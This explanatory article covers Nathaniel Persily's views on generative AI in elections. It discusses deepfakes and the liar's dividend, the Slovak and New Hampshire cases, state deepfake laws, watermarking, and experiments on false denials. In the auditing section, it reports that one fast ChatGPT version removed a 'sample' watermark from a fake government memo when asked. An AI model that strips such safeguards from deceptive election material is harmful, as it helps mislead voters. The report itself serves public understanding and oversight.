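# Nathaniel Persily on generative AI, deepfakes and the liar's dividend in elections

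## Who is Nathaniel Persily, and what is the liar's dividend?

Nathaniel Persily is a professor at Stanford Law School who studies the law of elections and the governance of technology. Since 2024 he has argued that generative AI harms elections less by fooling voters with fakes than by weakening their belief in what is real. If voters know that anyone can fabricate a convincing recording, a politician caught on a real recording can claim it is fake and hope to escape the consequences. Scholars call this benefit the liar's dividend.

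Persily came to the subject from election law. He co-wrote *The Law of Democracy*, a casebook on voting rights, redistricting and campaign finance, and courts have appointed him to help draw electoral districts in several states, according to Stanford University's page *Nathaniel Persily*. He was also senior research director of the Presidential Commission on Election Administration, which President Obama set up after voters queued for hours in 2012.

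His later work turned to the internet. In 2020 he and Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, edited *Social Media and Democracy*, a survey of what researchers then knew about platforms and politics. He helped lead the Stanford Cyber Policy Center and now co-directs the Stanford Law AI Initiative. Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (May 2026) announced a successor volume on AI and political science, also edited by Persily and Tucker.

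Some of his research examines how people come to believe false news. In five experiments he and his co-authors published in 2023, people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it, mainly when the search engine returned poor sources. A 2024 study of 139 viral articles on Twitter distinguished users who saw a story from those who saw it and were likely to believe it.

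### The terms

Generative AI means AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. A familiar example is ChatGPT, which can draft a campaign speech. Synthetic media is any image, audio or video that someone made or altered with AI, whether or not they meant to deceive. Before the 2024 US election, for instance, people circulated AI-generated pictures of a lawless America under an imagined second Biden term.

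A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not, such as the audio clip in which a Chicago mayoral candidate seemed to endorse police violence. A cheapfake misleads without AI. For example, a video of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was edited to make her seem drunk, and it spread quickly despite the crude editing. Jackson and Conroy (2024) describe these incidents in *Apocalypse later?*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank.

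Definitions of "deepfake" differ, so a count of deepfakes depends partly on which one the counter uses. The dictionary definition that US regulators adopted in 2024, for example, does not mention AI.

### Where the liar's dividend comes from

The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019), not Persily, coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, an article in the *California Law Review*. They had posted a draft in July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

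Most of *Deep Fakes* concerns fakes that people believe, such as forged sex videos, fakes that sabotage careers, invented atrocities, and a fabricated statement by a candidate on the eve of a vote. The liar's dividend is the last harm it lists, and Chesney and Citron call it "different in kind" because the lie is a denial.

1. Convincing fakes become possible, and then common. Chesney and Citron expected the tools to spread because the only scarce ingredient was knowledge. A government can guard plutonium, but it cannot do much about a published technique. By the time they wrote, a *New York Times* reporter had already used a free app to put his own face on a film star's body.
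2. The public learns about it, from the fakes themselves and from journalists, teachers and officials who warn against them.
3. A denial of true evidence becomes more believable. People who have learned that video can lie will be readier to doubt any video, and a guilty person can appeal to that doubt as easily as an innocent one.

The dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public", because people who know that recordings can be faked are more likely to believe a liar who calls a real one fake. The liar does not need to make a deepfake, or even to know how the technology works.

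Chesney and Citron also described a riskier tactic, in which the accused person fabricates a recording that seems to contradict the accusation. This could backfire badly if anyone exposed the forgery, so they thought it more likely to succeed where nobody involved had the technical skill to detect it. The term "liar's dividend" has come to mean the simpler tactic of calling real evidence fake.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which was a prediction. Education might instead make people better at telling real from fake, in which case a false denial would gain little. Chesney and Citron supported their view with general research on how people accept information they like and ignore the rest, and with the success of "fake news" as an all-purpose response to awkward reporting. They had no test of whether voters forgive a politician who dismisses a real recording as a deepfake.

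### Slovakia, September 2023

The public was at first more alarmed by the other danger, a fake released too late for anyone to correct it. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) collects such warnings, including Citron's that deepfakes could tip an election and a security specialist's scenario of one released two or three days before the vote. Nothing like that decided the 2020 election. Later, two incidents within four months matched that timing almost to the day.

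Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, Štefan Harabin, a former head of the country's Supreme Court, forwarded a recording of a fabricated conversation to his Telegram channel. Two voices discussed rigging the election by buying Romani votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists. One sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like Monika Tódová, a well-known investigative journalist. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) describes the clip as two minutes and thirteen seconds long, with odd pauses and wrong intonation. Tódová thought it too silly for anyone to believe, until friends told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it.

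Nobody has established who made the clip. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) traced it to a private Telegram account but no further. An official at the interior ministry suspected Russia but could not prove a connection. In a different clip, which circulated on 26 September, an imitation of Šimečka's voice promised a steep rise in beer prices. The AI Incident Database lists the two clips separately, though some later accounts treat them as one.

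The size of the audience is easier to estimate. Harabin's post drew about 13,000 views. The clip reached many more people after Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook that afternoon. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP counted more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post. People also shared it by chain email and in closed groups, where nobody could count the views.

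The timing made a reply harder because Slovak law imposes 48 hours of "election silence" before a vote. The police could issue only a vague warning about AI-generated recordings. AFP published its debunking shortly before ten that night.

Progressive Slovakia lost with 17.96 percent of the vote to 22.94 percent for Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation. Commentators abroad soon called it the first election that a deepfake had swung. The Dial made a similar claim in a line above its article, but conceded in the text that nobody can gauge the clip's influence.

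The case for a swing is weak. It rests on exit polls that put Šimečka ahead, but exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so their figures would already have included anyone the clip had turned two days earlier. The gap between those polls and the count needs another explanation. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) suggest in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. Before the vote, the Renner Institut (2023) had described Progressive Slovakia as closing on Smer week by week, so it was still behind. NDI's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023), an assessment by an American democracy organisation, called Smer's victory "not entirely unexpected".

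The vote count also suggests that the fake did not decide the election. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead. Even if each of the 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram had come from a different voter, more than half of those voters would have had to switch from Šimečka's party to Fico's to produce that lead. Some doubt remains because views on other channels were not counted, and because a fake can also affect a result by bringing angry people to the polls. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that this one did, but describes its own analysis as speculative.

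De Nadal and Jančárik put more weight on the state of the country before the clip appeared. Over half of Slovaks already believed stories about election manipulation. Some politicians also vouched for the recording. Marček told his followers he had no doubt it was real.

### New Hampshire, January 2024

The second case involved a political consultant, Steve Kramer, and a bill for $150. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received an automated call in a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. It dismissed Republican efforts to get them to vote as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told them to save their vote for November, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

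The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes how Kramer did it. He wrote the script himself, and an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, turned it into speech with commercial software from ElevenLabs. Kramer then chose a false caller ID, the phone number of a local Democrat running the write-in campaign for Biden, who was not on the ballot. A calling firm placed 9,581 calls in about an hour. The imitation of the president's voice was new and cheap, while automated calls and false numbers were old tools.

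No one knows how many people listened to the end, but the deception did not last long. The Democrat whose number Kramer had used began getting puzzled calls within minutes, reporters had the story by the next morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the call was fake.

There is no good measure of how many voters stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, so the call did not wreck his campaign, but his win is weak evidence about turnout. Three recipients who later sued had all realised that the caller was not Biden, and all voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). However, people who sue over a fake call are not a random sample of those who received it.

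The legal proceedings did not settle the matter either, because they concerned what Kramer did and intended. The FCC fined him $6 million and did not need to show that the deception worked. Fortune (2024) reported that it was the first fine the agency had proposed over generative AI. A state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*). Kramer testified that he meant the call as a warning about AI. The League of Women Voters announced that the final judgment in the voters' civil suit went against him on all four claims.

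The call worked as a warning. Coming so soon after Slovakia, it persuaded many people that there would be many similar fakes in 2024, when countries with more than half the world's population were due to vote. Jackson and Conroy quote a *Washington Post* headline from that April: "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them."

### Believing the false and doubting the true

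In both Slovakia and New Hampshire, someone wanted voters to believe false content. For a fake to change an election, it has to reach voters, some of them have to believe it, and enough of those have to vote differently or stay at home. In these two cases, there is good evidence about whether the fakes reached voters, patchy evidence about whether voters believed them, and almost no evidence about whether they affected votes.

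People can come to doubt true content even when no one has made a fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had "A.I.'d" a picture of the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs, so there was no deepfake for a platform to remove or a researcher to count. Jackson and Conroy note that this differs slightly from the situation Chesney and Citron had in mind, because Trump was denying evidence of a rival's popularity rather than escaping blame.

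The two harms can reinforce each other. *On the way to deep fake democracy?* (Łabuz and Nehring, 2024), a study of election deepfakes in 11 countries in 2023, links them to growing uncertainty among citizens. Even a fake that convinces nobody may make people more likely to distrust later recordings.

They also call for different responses. A police warning about AI recordings helps a voter who might otherwise have believed the Slovak clip. By Chesney and Citron's reasoning, it also makes it easier for a politician who is recorded taking a bribe to claim that the recording is fake. Šimečka correctly told voters that the recording of him was fake, but a guilty politician would have said the same. Voters who cannot examine the audio themselves have to decide whom to trust, and De Nadal and Jančárik report that only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before that election.

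## How does Persily think generative AI changes elections, and what rules does he favour?

Persily (2024), in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem*, wrote that AI "amplifies the abilities of all good and bad actors" to pursue the goals they have always had. A foreign intelligence service trying to interfere in another country's election, for example, can use generative AI to produce targeted disinformation cheaply, even if it has too few staff who write the language well. A candidate who can't afford advertisements, a jingle or a team to phone voters can use AI for all three when running against a well-funded incumbent.

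The essay appeared on 24 September 2024, six weeks before the US presidential election, in a collection of twelve essays on AI and democracy. Persily chaired the project with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the computer scientist Alex Pentland and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. They modelled the collection on *The Federalist Papers*, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution, according to Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024). A UCLA law journal reprinted Persily's essay in 2025.

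Real cases much like Persily's examples have since come to light. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that they had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their copy, and that legitimate outlets published some of it. Planting false stories is an old tactic, but these operatives used ChatGPT in place of a writing staff. Publication alone does not show that the stories changed any votes.

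Campaigns have also begun to use chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Persily's claim is about what people intend, so it does not cover an honest candidate whose badly supervised chatbot misleads voters by accident.

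If Persily is right that the same tool serves both spies and underfunded challengers, banning it would hurt both, and the challengers are more likely to obey the ban.

### Social media spreads disinformation, and AI generates it

Persily had worked out much of this by January 2024, when he spoke at a meeting of the National Conference of State Legislatures. In his slides, *Democracy and Elections in the Age of AI*, he asks how AI might affect elections and begins his answer with "We don't really know".

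He then compared AI with social media, which had earlier alarmed people who study elections. Social media companies distribute and amplify disinformation, while AI systems generate it. He expected AI to manipulate people as targeted advertising already did, but more precisely and at lower cost. He also saw a change in surveillance, since governments as well as platforms could use AI to mine data about whole populations. Finally, he compared market power, noting that a few platforms control much of what people see and only a few companies make large language models, though open-source models complicate the comparison.

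A fake does no harm if nobody distributes it, so the effect of AI depends partly on how well platforms police what their users post. Persily told the legislators that this policing was getting worse just as disinformation was becoming cheaper to make. Twitter's transformation into X had disrupted the industry's moderation practices and reduced cooperation between platforms on new threats. Other companies had cut their safety and election teams, partly under political pressure.

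Persily later gave more weight to open models, which anyone can download and adapt. In *The future of AI and democracy*, a Stanford Engineering interview after the 2024 elections, he said that more than 60,000 variants were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI like social media, where a government can regulate a handful of companies. Open models increase competition and help poorer countries, but a rule that depends on the maker's cooperation will not bind someone who has downloaded and changed a model.

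### Text, images, audio and video

For each kind of media, Persily gave the legislators a cause for concern and a reason for caution. He put question marks after his reasons for caution about audio and video.

| Medium | Cause for concern | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | People can flood the internet with it | Production cost was not the bottleneck, and existing countermeasures may work |
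| Images | Fakes are impossible to detect | Photoshop was already good, yet faked pictures were not everywhere in US campaigns |
| Audio | Fake robocalls and recordings | Existing laws may cover them |
| Video | Persuasive deepfakes | Mainstream media may act as a check |

The essay *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* supports his caution about text, arguing that generative AI gives people who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". That claim fits awkwardly with his own example of the intelligence service, which was held back by a shortage of good writers. Both can be right about different people. AI-generated text gives little to domestic partisans, who have never lacked writers, but much more to a foreign government working in a language that few of its staff know.

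The concern about images has largely come true. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults could identify pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71 percent of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54 percent, which is close to chance. Persily was cautious because campaigns could have faked pictures for years and mostly had not. But asking a chatbot for a picture doesn't take the skill and time that Photoshop does, so campaigns' past restraint is a weak guide to what they will do now.

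The New Hampshire robocall provided the test for audio within two weeks of his talk. Existing law only partly covered the call. The FCC's rules against false caller IDs applied, but the state charges against Steve Kramer failed. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Gardner and Cleland, 2026) describes his defence's argument that the state laws did not fit the facts, because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot.

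To counter fake videos, Persily was relying on journalists to expose them and on voters to believe the journalists. He has since become less hopeful about voters. In September 2026, he said in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were "losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true" and that AI made this worse.

According to Stanford Law School, by May 2024 Persily had narrowed the case for fearing synthetic media to two possible reasons. It might be "uniquely persuasive", or it might reach an audience that other media could not. Both reasons depend on a comparison with what people could already do without AI. The crudely edited video of Nancy Pelosi spread widely, so a deepfake of her would have to convince more people, or different people, before anyone could blame AI for the extra harm. The New Hampshire call reached voters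 like any other robocall, so the case for treating it as a new danger depends on whether the president's voice made it more convincing.

These tests measure only the harm that fakes do by persuading people, and leave out the doubt they can cast on real recordings.

### Why he thinks politicians matter more than the technology

Persily ended his talk by warning the legislators not to expect too much from any of this, good or bad. He said polarisation and distrust were already deeply rooted, and technology might make them worse or slightly better. He wrote on one slide, "So long as elites propagate lies, their followers will believe them."

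The reasoning is that someone who believes an election was stolen because a trusted politician said so did not need a forged video to convince them, and will not change their mind if a platform removes one. Lawrence Norden, who runs the elections programme at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, described a similar problem. He said that the president and his administration were repeating falsehoods about US elections, and called this "a massive challenge" (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). The administration had also cut the federal support that helped election officials protect their systems and spread accurate information.

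However, AI can strengthen the lies, because a politician who alleges fraud is more convincing with footage to point to, and AI makes footage easy to produce. The registrar of Los Angeles County reported that people had used AI to alter public video of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary to support claims of fraud. Gardner and Cleland write that election officials now worry more about fabricated evidence of this kind than about a fake candidate advert. Persily may be right that a politician's followers would believe the lie anyway, but fabricated evidence could also persuade other people.

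### The rules he favours

Persily proposes modest rules because he thinks the technology matters less than the politics. He calls rules on AI in political advertisements "low hanging fruit", and he would also require disclosure labels, which tell people that content was made or altered with AI, to stop people from deceiving others with cloned voices, as he told Stanford Engineering. A label rule for cloned voices might have closed the gap in the New Hampshire case, because it would have applied whether or not Biden was formally a candidate.

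He would also curb the use of chatbots for essential facts about voting, such as the location of a polling place. A wrong answer can make someone lose their vote, whatever their politics. The month after he suggested this to the legislators, researchers reported that Google's Gemini had got nearly two-thirds of their election questions wrong, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*.

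Chatbots have improved since then, at least on related questions. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center put false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud to six chatbots, and all six refused to endorse them, even under pressure. Their remaining errors were mostly in the details. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Persily's limit still makes sense, though, because rejecting a conspiracy theory is easier than giving the right address for a polling place that moved last month. Ahmed, who worked on the study, still sends voters to their local election office for such facts.

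For AI companies, Persily favours a system of private auditors modelled on finance. He doubts that governments have enough experts to enforce ambitious rules, and cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the difficulty. Its drafters had worked for years on a law that did not cover generative AI, and had to rewrite it after ChatGPT appeared. Under his proposal, the companies would pay outside auditors, and the state would regulate the auditors to limit conflicts of interest, so that the companies are not "checking their own homework".

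He admits that such conflicts are a persistent problem, since auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them. Still, the Brennan Center's tests suggest that outside checks can be useful. One version of ChatGPT agreed to make a fake government memo only with a "sample" watermark and refused to remove it, but a faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October.

Persily opposes a general ban on AI tools in politics, and told the legislators that it would be "a fool's errand". Some of his colleagues would regulate even less than he proposes. In the same collection of essays, the economist John Cochrane argued that AI regulation, not AI, threatens democracy, because competition among media, universities and civil society will correct AI's harms.

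### What happened to the state laws

State legislators have gone further than Persily advised. Around the 2024 election, 16 states passed laws on AI in campaigns, many requiring disclaimers on synthetic media close to a vote, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. By the November 2026 midterms, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, while Congress had passed almost nothing on the subject.

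Courts have ruled against the broader laws. California's AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received it sue. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. The court found that the law also covered parody and satire, and that the state could have relied on people to answer false speech with true speech. A court also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

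A Texas law from 2019 has survived, but nobody has yet brought the kind of challenge that defeated California's law, so this does not prove it is constitutional. The Texas law applies only to a fabricated video of a real person, distributed within 30 days of an election with intent both to deceive and to harm a candidate or influence the result. Because it covers only video, it would not apply to a call like the one in New Hampshire.

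Gardner and Cleland want legislators to punish narrow kinds of deception, whatever tool a person uses. They note that courts have generally accepted disclosure rules more readily than bans, which supports Persily's preference for disclosure. But labelling rules also lead to disputes. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advert by a Republican campaign for governor because it carried no label, and the Republican replied that it was satire. Many states have looser rules for obvious satire, so someone has to decide what counts as obvious, possibly within days of a vote.

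None of these laws helps much against the liar's dividend, because they apply to people who make or spread fakes, not to politicians who dismiss real recordings as fake. Courts would probably strike down a law against such false denials, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* that the First Amendment generally protects even lies.

### Watermarks and detection

Technical marks could in principle help with both problems. A watermark is a signal inside content that identifies it as AI-made. Provenance data is a record attached to a file that shows how it was made and any later changes. Persily encouraged watermarking in January 2024, but warned the legislators that it was technically difficult and might not work fast enough to make a difference.

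Tests by the Brennan Center in 2026 support his doubts. The center asked AI tools for deceptive election images, video and audio, and every tool it tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. It then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, and most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves.

California's AI Transparency Act then came into force. It requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools. When the Brennan Center repeated its test, the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images. They failed because most chatbots do not look for the digital labels the law requires, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. Companies could presumably fix this, since reading a label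 is easier than judging an image by its appearance. Gemini put a visible watermark on its images in the spring of 2026 but had stopped by October.

Watermarks can also burden the wrong people. In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it would watermark Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method slightly shifts the model's word choices, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised and will mostly burden people who use the tools properly. Someone who wants to deceive voters can switch to an open model without a watermark.

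Unreliable detection also makes it harder to defend a genuine recording. Suppose a politician calls a real video fake and a voter asks a chatbot to check. The chatbot may correctly label the video as real, but if it usually labels fakes as real too, its answer gives the voter no reason to disbelieve the politician.

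## Why does he think doubt about real content does more harm than fakes?

In his Stanford Engineering podcast interview with host Russ Altman after the 2024 elections, Persily said the deeper problem with synthetic media is that it undermines people's belief in true content. Altman wondered whether this might also do some good, since people may pause and think harder about what to believe if nobody trusts anything, provided they have a way to check their suspicions.

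Persily said that most of the information people come across in daily life is true, so the more of it they doubt, the harder it is for them to make decisions, political or otherwise. He thinks general suspicion also makes lying easier and drives people back to the sources they already trust, leaving Democrats and Republicans without any shared authority.

The first reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman reads 1,000 items, of which 950 are true and 50 false, and believes them all. She then hears so much about deepfakes that she believes only half of the true items and half of the false ones. She now believes 25 fewer falsehoods but also 475 fewer truths, or 19 truths lost for every falsehood avoided.

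The example assumes above all that suspicion falls equally on true and false items. If she grew suspicious only of the false ones, she would lose nothing. But even if she rejected all 50 falsehoods, she would be wrong more often than if she had believed everything if she also rejected more than 50 of the 950 truths. The example also gives every item the same weight, although believing one forged recording on the eve of a vote could matter more than disbelieving 19 accurate weather reports. And it counts every true report she doubts as lost, although someone who is unsure about a report can wait for a second one.

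There is some evidence that suspicion extends to true items. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, cite five studies in which warnings about disinformation made people find both true and false information less credible. The arithmetic doesn't depend on true and false items losing credibility equally, which this evidence doesn't establish.

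Persily's point about trusted sources concerns voters as a group. It is sensible for one voter to rely on a familiar source, but when the two parties' voters rely on different people, no newspaper or court can settle for both sides whether a recording is real.

### What happens when people check

Altman's hopeful kind of scepticism depends on people checking what they doubt, and Persily had already helped to test one common method, searching online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles.

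In the first of their five experiments, 3,006 people saw articles within 48 hours of publication. Searching made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19 percent. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent switched to calling it true. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves. A third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checkers had had time to assess them, and the effect was about as large.

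The fifth experiment recorded what Google returned, which helps to explain the result. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77 percent of their searches returned at least one unreliable news source, compared with 21 percent of other searches. One false story predicted an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned no unreliable sources, while 63 percent of searches with both words returned at least one. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so a search for it mostly returns sources that do.

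This is evidence against Altman's hope, but it is not direct evidence for Persily's argument, because searching made people more trusting rather than more doubtful. In the first experiment, searching also raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points. If the same effects held for the 1,000 items in the example, searching would add about 68 true beliefs and 3 false ones, a net benefit by Persily's own reasoning. The balance would be worse for people who search only for stories that already look suspicious, since more of those are false. Aslett and colleagues ran the fifth experiment in 2021, before people could ask ChatGPT such questions.

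### Alarm as a harm in itself

In the abstract of his 2024 essay, Persily also wrote that panic over AI had "proven to be more of a democracy problem" than the imagery AI creates. He pointed to surveys in which a majority of Americans said that AI-generated disinformation would determine the outcome of the 2024 election. Someone who believes this before the vote has a reason to reject the result if her side loses, even if no fake reached any voter. Unlike the liar's dividend, this harm doesn't depend on a politician denying a real recording.

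Simon and Altay (2025) share this worry. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, they argue that talk of AI deciding elections could make people doubt results and even stop voting, partly because people tend to think others are easier to fool than themselves. They cite a survey in which four out of five Americans expressed some worry about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. But worrying about AI is a much weaker opinion than expecting it to decide an election, and worried people may read more about it because they are worried. Simon and Altay also accept that underreacting to AI's risks could do more harm in the long run than overreacting.

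Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested the effect of alarm directly in May 2022 by dividing 1,790 Americans into three groups. One group read an alarmist article about disinformation. Another read a balanced article that cited the same studies, along with others that found false news reached few people and had little effect on them. The third read nothing.

People who read no article already rated made-up news as a serious problem, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The alarmist article raised that rating by 0.17 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarmist article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and increased support for restricting speech online by the same amount, while the balanced article had neither effect.

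These changes are small, and the last two are barely statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to build up as people read more warnings, which is plausible, but they tested the effect of only a single article. They found no effect on whether people thought it important to accept election results, which is the harm that matters most to the argument about panic. Their articles were also about disinformation in general, and came months before ChatGPT made AI a common worry. The evidence that panic harms democracy is therefore weaker than Persily's abstract suggests.

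Warning people about the liar's dividend could do similar harm, because nobody can explain it without saying that fakes have become convincing. Persily says so whenever he makes his case in public. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) call it ironic that raising awareness of deepfakes can add to uncertainty and distrust.

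Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test a warning of this kind. It might do less damage than a warning about deepfakes because it casts doubt on the politician's denial as well as the recording. The success of the balanced article also suggests that wording matters a good deal. However, Schiff and colleagues advise readers who hear such a denial to search for confirmation, and searching can backfire when the results are poor. People who learn to distrust denials may also disbelieve an innocent politician who truthfully says a recording is fake, as Michal Šimečka did in Slovakia.

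### Do false denials work?

The same three researchers, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, ran the main experiments on whether a politician gains by calling a true story fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each person learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive remark. Some watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript.

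Most participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two false denials written by the researchers. One appealed to general uncertainty, on the grounds that "you can't know what's true these days" with so much misinformation around. The other blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments, one in 2021 and an exact repeat in 2022, compared text with video. The table shows how much each denial raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

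| Evidence | Type of denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Appeals to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Appeals to uncertainty | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | Blames opponents | No clear effect | 0.14 |

The denials worked well against text. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a denial. The denials even worked on supporters of the other party. Across the four experiments that used silence as the comparison, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among the politician's own party and by 0.17 among the opposing one.

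In these experiments, false denials could work against a transcript but mostly failed against the video it came from, which suggests that people still believed what they saw. This is a problem for Persily because his argument is about recordings, and politicians could call newspaper reports false long before AI.

Another experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could be chance. So Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than they always did. But they say plain denials may also have become more effective now that people know how much misinformation there is, a possibility their experiment could not test.

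A politician's false denial also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. This is evidence against the idea that one lie makes people more suspicious in general, although few participants trusted the media to begin with, and each saw at most a couple of denials. Some evidence showed that a fact-check could cancel the politician's gain from the denial, but the gain in that experiment was already small.

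The experiments may be out of date. The last two took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so all five came before most people had used a tool that could generate a convincing picture or voice. The only denial that worked against video came in the later experiment, when just 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in 2021. Chesney and Citron's theory predicts that denials will work better as more people learn about deepfakes, but the later experiment also used a different survey company and came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high. Moreover, the successful denial blamed opponents, while the appeal to uncertainty, which is closer to what Chesney and Citron described, still failed against video.

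Schiff and colleagues did not test audio without video, the format of both the Slovak clip and the New Hampshire call. Audio gives people less evidence to judge by than video does, so a false denial might work better against it.

### Newer experiments

A more recent experiment found that false denials can work against video. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026) showed a real clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech to a German sample of 182 people, most of them students. Half the clips showed Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and half showed Robin Comey, a Democratic representative in Connecticut. The researchers told participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either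 apologised or called the video a deepfake.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The claim also made people more likely to think someone had manipulated the video. In Comey's case, the average answer moved from leaning towards genuine to roughly undecided.

This is good evidence that a politician's denial can make people doubt a real video. It is weaker evidence that lying helps the politician, because the researchers had no group that saw the video without a response. A politician who apologizes admits to being drunk at work, so the apology may have lowered the ratings more than the lie raised them. The researchers' own analysis supports this, since the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership scores. The participants also knew little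 about either politician. American voters would have party loyalties and news coverage to draw on, which could make a false denial more or less effective.

Other recent experiments suggest that fakes themselves harm the people they target. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. Fake videos hurt an innocent politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for him or her, while text-only fakes did neither. Cheapfakes did as much harm as deepfakes, and journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish study in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate also reduced support for their targets, though not consistently more than the same falsehoods in plain text.

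Together with the results of Schiff and colleagues, these findings suggest that politicians have difficulty convincingly denying a video, whether it is real or fake. That would protect voters from a guilty politician's lie, but make it hard for an innocent one to rebut a forgery. Persily could answer that participants in an experiment have to watch the fake, whereas most voters never see one. His ranking of the two harms therefore depends on how many people see fakes and how they react to them.

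### Whether people will still care

In September 2026 Persily repeated the ranking to Axios, for an article about an AI-generated campaign advert. He also worried that the more artificial media people consume, the less able they will be to tell true from false, "and also the less that they might care".

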